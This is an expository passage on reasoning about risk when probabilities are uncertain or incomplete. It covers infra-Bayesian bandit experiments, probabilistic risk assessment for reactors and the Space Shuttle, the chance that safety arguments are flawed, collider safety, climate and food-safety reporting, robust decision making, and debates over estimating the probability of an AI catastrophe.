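In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses can't include an exact description of the world. The theory changed how the agent revises its set of probabilities. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis, unlike one of AIXI's, can be a credal set, so it can describe some features of the world and leave others open. The agent may give ordinary probabilities to some hypotheses and leave others unweighted, and it chooses its policy by maxmin.

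Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, describe the version they programmed. Each member of the set is an "affine measure", which consists of a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a scale λ and an offset *b*. If *f* is the reward in each history, the member's value for it is

λ × (expected value of *f* under μ) + *b*.

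The agent can start with λ = 1 and *b* = 0, which gives an ordinary expected value. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes their probability and adds to *b* the expected reward it would have earned in them. It then rescales all the members in the same way, which doesn't affect how it ranks its options.

The engineer's ticket shows what the offset does. Let *c* be a member's credence that there is a channel. The engineer planned to buy the ticket whatever she saw. "Channel" has landed face up, an outcome to which every member had given a probability of one half.

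| Choice now | Value in the histories that remain | Offset from the histories ruled out | Total | Lowest total for *c* from 0.2 to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 50*c* | 50(1 − *c*) | 50 | 50 |
| Keep the 40 dollars | 20 | 50(1 − *c*) | 70 − 50*c* | 30 |

She now buys the ticket, as she had planned. The probability distribution that makes the ticket nearly worthless after "channel" also implies that it would have been valuable after "no channel", and the offset takes that value into account. If the set has only one distribution, the offset is the same for every choice, and the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian.

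The drawback of this consistency is that the engineer's choice depends on rewards in histories she knows did not happen. Elga's question about Sally applies here too. Someone who cares only about the money she can still win might ask why it should matter what she would have won if the coin had landed the other way. A defender can answer that the plan had an expected value of 50 dollars under every member of the set, 10 more than keeping the money, and that only an agent who sticks to the plan gets that benefit.

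### Tests on bandit problems

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported the first working infra-Bayesian learning program. They tested it mainly on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown chances of paying out. Regret is again the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true chances. They first gave the program a set with a single member, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian program in four problems.

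In the next test, the first arm's chance of paying out was between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's was between 0.4 and 0.8. The chances could change at every step, and an adversary might be choosing them. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret could reach 0.3 per step if the chances were 0.7 and 0.4. A Bayesian agent that was certain of the wrong chances might always choose the first arm, and its regret could reach 0.5 per step.

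The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Aryal and colleagues gave the Bayesian agents priors that put all their probability on one corner of the allowed range. They acknowledge that a uniform prior would also have led a Bayesian to the second arm, and that the test doesn't show meaningful learning by either agent. The infra-Bayesian agent would stay with the second arm even if the first kept paying more, which makes sense if an adversary is setting a trap but otherwise wastes money.

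In another test, the agent did have to learn. One arm gave a reward 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, but the agent wasn't told which was which. In a "risky" world, unlike a "safe" one, the better arm also had a small chance of losing 1,000 units of reward. The reported regrets imply that this chance was about 1 per cent and that each run lasted 100 steps. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm was better, but none for whether the world was risky.

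Aryal and colleagues compared it with two kinds of Bayesian agent. The greedy agent always chooses the arm with the higher expected reward. The Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current credences, and chooses the best arm under that hypothesis.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
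|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

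When nearly all worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, and far better than one whose prior made the danger very unlikely. When nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the greedy Bayesian's. It lost almost 0.4 per step, which is the full difference between the arms, so it must have learned which arm was better and then avoided it.

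A Bayesian with the right prior was justified in taking the better arm in those mostly safe worlds. That arm's expected reward was about 0.6 per step even after allowing for the possible catastrophe, compared with 0.3 for the other arm. But the percentiles make the Bayesian agents look safer than they were, because only 1 per cent of the worlds were risky, and these hardly affect the median or the 95th percentile. An owner who could not survive a single catastrophe might still prefer the infra-Bayesian agent's results.

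Aryal and colleagues say that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of steps, and that the program handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. The agent's caution also depended on what they had put in the set. It avoided the trap because one of the two kinds of world it considered was risky. If they had left that kind out, its worst case would have been a safe world, and it would have chosen the trapped arm as readily as the misinformed Bayesians did.

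## What risk analysis can and cannot put a number on

Like Aryal and colleagues' agent, analysts who estimate the risk of a reactor or a spacecraft depend on someone having thought of the dangers that matter. But engineers have been publishing such estimates since the 1970s, and enough accidents have happened to compare the estimates with the record.

The usual definition of risk in this work comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They split the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s*, with its probability *p* and damage *x*, makes a triplet (*s*, *p*, *x*), and the risk is the set of all triplets. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the nuclear industry and the American nuclear regulator have made particular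 use of this definition.

An engineer might describe the next fifty years of a dam like this:

| Scenario | Probability | Damage (millions of dollars) | Chance of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate jams and fields flood | 10% | 2 | 11.5% |
| The spillway blocks and water damages the wall | 1.4% | 50 | 1.5% |
| The wall collapses | 0.1% | 2,000 | 0.1% |

Plotting the last column against damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick call a risk curve. The expected damage is 2.9 million dollars. Another dam certain to need 2.9 million dollars of repairs would have the same expected damage, but nobody living below it would fear for their life. Kaplan and Garrick therefore reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence.

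The engineer will rarely be sure of the probabilities in such a table. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish frequency from probability. A scenario's frequency is how often it would happen if the same dam could be run many times, and her probability is her degree of belief. She might be 90 per cent confident that the wall would collapse in no more than 3 runs in 1,000. If she needs a single probability, she can average over the frequencies she considers possible. Kaplan and Garrick hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same curves, but Bayes' rule guarantees this only if they start from the same prior.

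### Scenarios left off the list

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full risk assessment of commercial nuclear reactors. Critics objected that the study was bound to be incomplete because the list of possible accidents is endless. They also argued that the accidents to worry about were the ones its analysts had missed.

Kaplan and Garrick reply that any alternative to building reactors has an incomplete list too, so incompleteness alone isn't a reason to choose one over the other. This is fair if the lists are about equally incomplete, which is doubtful when one option is new and the other has been in use for a century. They also suggest adding a catch-all category and estimating its frequency like any other. Analysts can always use as evidence the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet, since anything that had would be on the list.

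Suppose dams of one type have operated for 10,000 dam-years without an unlisted kind of failure. One engineer initially expected such a failure once in 1,000 dam-years, and another expected one in a million. If both started with an exponential distribution for the failure rate, in which low rates are more probable than high ones, Bayes' rule changes their estimates to one in 11,000 and about one in 1,010,000. The first estimate has fallen by a factor of 11 and the second by only about 1%, and they still differ by a factor of more than 90.

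A count of zero unlisted accidents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because analysts add each surprise to the list once it has happened, and so the count returns to zero however often surprises occur. The Good–Turing rule gave a 7 per cent chance that the dam authority's next incident would have a new cause. That figure came from fourteen causes that had each occurred once, all of which are now on the list. An analyst who treated the catch-all as an ordinary category with no incidents in 200 would estimate about half of one per cent. Kaplan and Garrick are right that analysts can sometimes put a number on the catch-all, but the number of listed entries that began as surprises is better evidence for it than the count of unlisted accidents.

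The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is more cautious in its handbook on probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). The handbook separates the randomness that a risk model describes from the analysts' uncertainty about the model, and divides that uncertainty into three kinds.

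Parameter uncertainty concerns the numbers that go into the model, such as how often a valve fails to open. Analysts represent it with a probability distribution and carry it through the calculation, which must account for any uncertain number that several parts share. Suppose an accident happens only if two identical valves both fail, and the valves have the same chance of failing, which is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 9 per cent. The chance that both fail is then the average of 0.01 per cent and 0.81 per cent, or 0.41 per cent, because if one valve is unreliable, so is the other. Squaring the average failure chance of 5 per cent would give only 0.25 per cent.

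Model uncertainty arises when experts don't agree on how to represent something, such as the behaviour of a coolant pump's seals after the pump loses cooling. Analysts choose one assumption and check how much the result changes under others.

Completeness uncertainty concerns what the model leaves out. If analysts know about an omission, such as earthquakes or accidents while the reactor is shut down, they can extend the model or use a deliberately pessimistic calculation to show that the omitted risk is too small to matter. Drouin and colleagues offer no calculation for omissions that nobody has recognised, and rely instead on other methods such as safety margins. For example, an engineer might build a spillway for a larger flood than she expects. The extra capacity can protect the dam against dangers she has not thought of, but she still has to decide how much to add.

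### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. He noted that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

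The Shuttle flew 135 times, and two flights, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, ended in disaster. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, the probability of at least two losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been 39 per cent.

The managers did not base their figure on a careful analysis. Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces the figure to the Moon programme of the 1960s. An analysis gave that programme less than a 5 per cent chance of success, and NASA's administrator stopped such analyses because he feared the numbers would do irreparable harm. Analysts later had to study the Shuttle because it was to carry plutonium. They found that solid-fuel boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA assumed 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. Feynman, using the record of nearly 2,900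 solid-rocket flights, thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

Managers had also misread warnings. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design had not allowed for any erosion, so the damage meant that there was no safety factor and that nobody understood the joint.

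The engineers were probably too optimistic as well. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used thirty years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, give his result for the first flight as 1 in 12. Hamlin found that the risk hardly improved over the first 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after accidents. But the estimated risk rose by about 80 per cent when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, because more debris then struck the Shuttle.

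The reconstruction is itself a model, and its makers knew about both accidents. If the risk was 1 in 12 on each of the first 24 flights, the chance that all of them would return safely, as they did, was only about 12 per cent. NASA may have been lucky, or the reconstruction's estimate may be somewhat too high.

Benjamin and colleagues then estimate that the real risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a thorough analysis would have shown without the lessons of the two accidents. For early Soviet launchers of the Soyuz family, the initial risk from all causes was about ten times the risk from known ones, and for the American Atlas it was about three times. For the Delta rocket the ratio was close to one, because its designers had already replaced parts that failed in its predecessor. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based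 on Historical Flight Data*, also find that new vehicles fail much more often on early flights than risk assessments predict. They explain that the assessments usually describe a mature vehicle, from which flight experience has already removed many faults.

An analyst could use these ratios to set a margin for scenarios that nobody has listed, for example by multiplying a new rocket's calculated risk by five. But the ratios run from one to ten, so she would have to judge which earlier rockets hers resembles, just as an engineer has to choose comparable dams. The ratios also reflect failures to weigh known dangers correctly. *Challenger*'s engineers, for example, already knew about the damaged rings.

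### Reactors that melted

The *Reactor Safety Study* predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. The first two happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the prediction.

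These figures don't refute the prediction outright. At one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, 15,000 reactor-years would produce 0.75 accidents on average, with about a 4 per cent chance of three or more. The count is also open to argument. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, and *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a total of three to five events, depending on how one counts. Five independent accidents would have had only about a one in 1,000 chance, but the three at Fukushima weren't independent, because a single tsunami caused them all. The study that made the prediction was also about American reactors, and Chernobyl's was a Soviet design.

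We can learn more from the causes of the accidents than from their number. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked instruments to show the operators what was happening, a factor the study had left out of its estimate. At Chernobyl, the operators took actions that existing analyses didn't cover. Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known risk, though they acknowledge that some would disagree. One accident from known causes in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction of one in 20,000. A single accident is weak evidence, but it suggests that the study estimated the risk from the scenarios it considered better than it estimated the total risk.

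The gap is larger for costs. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* compares the risk curves from safety studies with 99 nuclear events between 1952 and 2009. It finds that the studies underestimate the frequency of events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about a hundred.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

Accident records can correct an estimate of one in 20,000, but not one of one in a billion. Suppose a safety report gives an experiment a one in a billion chance of causing a global catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the report has given the chance of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. The probability rules give

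*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

The report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), which is 10<sup>−9</sup>. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is

10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>,

or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so a report that claimed a risk of 10<sup>−40</sup> would leave the answer practically unchanged.

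Retraction rates give some evidence of how often scientific work is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but not every serious mistake leads to a retraction. Flaws can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model omitted a reaction involving lithium-7. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric.

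The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to justify, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody has much idea what it should be. The result depends on it almost entirely:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

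A flaw in an argument for safety doesn't show that the activity is dangerous. If a safety report turns out to be worthless, its reader must rely on whatever she had reason to believe without it. That may be enough, as when people know without a report that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues add that no known mechanism makes dropping the pencil more dangerous than holding on to it. For an experiment unlike any before, the reader may have almost nothing else to rely on. She can then say that the risk is between one in a billion and one in 1,000, but she has no better reason to choose one in a million than any other figure in that range.

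Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw in the report is more likely to have led it to understate the danger than to overstate it, because almost any other figure is higher than one in a billion. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and readers should accept the report's number, the 10 per cent chance that they are right raises the average risk to about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

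### Particle colliders

The paper grew out of a dispute about particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the stated bound.

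The safety case ignored survival bias, and the collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the error. But their bound on the risk, one in a trillion a year, is lower than the original. The episode shows that experts can overlook a flaw in an important safety argument, and that such a flaw does not necessarily mean the danger is greater than they estimated.

Fears about the Large Hadron Collider centred on black holes it might create. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that the collider was safe. Several theories imply that any such black holes would decay at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes should keep an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would get stuck in the Earth, which has survived them. If that is wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed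 white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

Layering independent arguments reduces the need to know how likely a catastrophe is if all of them are flawed, a number nobody can supply. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Even if a catastrophe were certain in that case, it would add only one in a million to the risk. But independence is hard to achieve, since arguments that rely on the same physics may fail together.

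Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers how a court should handle such a case. It reports that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup>, and objects that the estimate is far more likely than that to be wrong. Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They did not think the safety report justified that much confidence, and called for more analysis.

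The collider has since run for years without harm, but because of the same survival bias, this settles less than it seems to.

### Reporting what has no number

Official bodies have to advise governments even when their experts can't agree on a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, uses two scales. Its 2010 guidance ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent and "virtually certain" at least 99 per cent. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Authors are not supposed to read it as a probability.

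For a scenario with very high emissions, the IPCC's 2021 report gives a likely sea level rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out, because scientists don't understand well enough how ice sheets might collapse. The report gives no probability for the higher figure, but an engineer designing a sea wall can still check what 2 metres would do to the wall.

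This system has no rule for combining the scales, so the engineer may not know whether "very likely" with medium confidence is more or less alarming than "likely" with high confidence. In 2018, Casey Helgeson, Richard Bradley and Brian Hill proposed using sets of probabilities, with wider sets for higher confidence. An expert might give a dam a 1 to 2 per cent chance of failing with medium confidence, and 0.5 to 3 per cent with high confidence. Someone with more at stake could insist on the wider range. This would make the scales consistent, although experts would still have to decide where each range ends.

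The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, presses its experts harder for numbers. In its 2018 guidance, EFSA asks them to list every source of uncertainty they can identify and express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability or a range of probabilities. An expert who can't narrow the range at all gives 0 to 100 per cent, which EFSA reports as "inconclusive". The experts must describe any sources they can't include in words next to the number, because the number holds only under the assumptions they made about those sources.

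This is more useful to a decision maker than a separate confidence scale, because it shows what the probability leaves out. Ord and colleagues' safety report would have had to state that its one-in-a-billion estimate assumed the argument was sound. But EFSA's experts can only list the gaps they notice. Their conclusions still depend on their having missed no important gap, and nobody can describe a missed gap in words or put a number on it.

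### Plans that do tolerably in many futures

Robust decision making tests a plan without first assigning probabilities to possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with different assumptions. They identify the conditions under which the plan does badly, change it to cope with them, and run it again. They aim for a plan that does tolerably well in most futures, even if another plan would do better in the future that seems most likely.

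Lempert and David Groves (2010) applied it to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles. They found that the agency's plan could become very expensive if rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked through to the groundwater. Letting the agency monitor supplies and add measures when shortages threatened removed 72 per cent of the high-cost outcomes. Starting some of the work on groundwater storage and recycled water early removed more than 80 per cent. People didn't have to agree on how likely a dry future was, because they no longer had to choose between preparing for it fully and ignoring it.

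The percentage of simulated futures in which a system fails is easy to misread because it depends on which futures analysts choose to simulate. Suppose a dam's spillway fails only if extreme rainfall increases by more than 20 per cent. If analysts spread their simulated futures evenly over increases from 0 to 40 per cent, the spillway fails in half of them. If they spread them evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, it fails in four fifths, although neither the spillway nor the climate has changed. Anyone who treats the share of failures as a reason to act is in effect using a prior that gives every simulated future the same weight.

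Defenders can answer that the counts only guide the search, and that the useful result is the list of conditions under which a plan fails. The owner can then judge whether a 20 per cent increase is plausible enough to pay for a larger spillway. This is often easier than giving a full probability distribution, but it still requires a judgement about likelihood. If the simulation leaves out software, no number of runs will show that a software fault can make the spillway gates fail.

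### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Anyone estimating the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe has no accident record like the Shuttle's and no accepted model like a reactor's. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. That month Soares, who defended single credences for every question, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, that any AI far more capable than humans and built with methods like today's would kill everyone.

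In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates of AI risk. They argue that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. They find neither for AI risk, and regard the published estimates as personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. They would prefer that governments make society more resilient, a policy that helps under many views of the future.

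*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough figures by comparing AI with *Challenger*. The engineers who opposed the launch had no large statistical trials either, and decision-makers have to work with contested expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. The two cases differ more than the comparison suggests, because Feynman had nearly 2,900 rocket flights to count. But the paper is right that decision-makers can't avoid choosing. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience also relies on some view of which dangers are serious enough to prepare for.

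Part of the dispute may be about what the numbers include. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, observes that some people report what their model of the future implies, while others first allow for gaps in the model. A listener who expects that allowance will think a speaker who gives a 90 per cent chance of doom is absurdly confident, and will stop listening to their reasons. The post proposes that speakers say which kind of figure they are giving, for example "90 per cent on my model, before allowing for what it may have missed".

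The label would prevent some misunderstandings, but it doesn't settle how large the allowance should be. Suppose two people accept the same model, which gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, and agree that there is a 30 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. One thinks the chance of catastrophe in that case is 10 per cent, and arrives at 66 per cent overall. The other, like a commenter on the post, sees no reason to be reassured when a model fails, and so puts it at 80 per cent and arrives at 87 per cent overall. They disagree about the chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong, which Ord and colleagues could not supply for the collider either.
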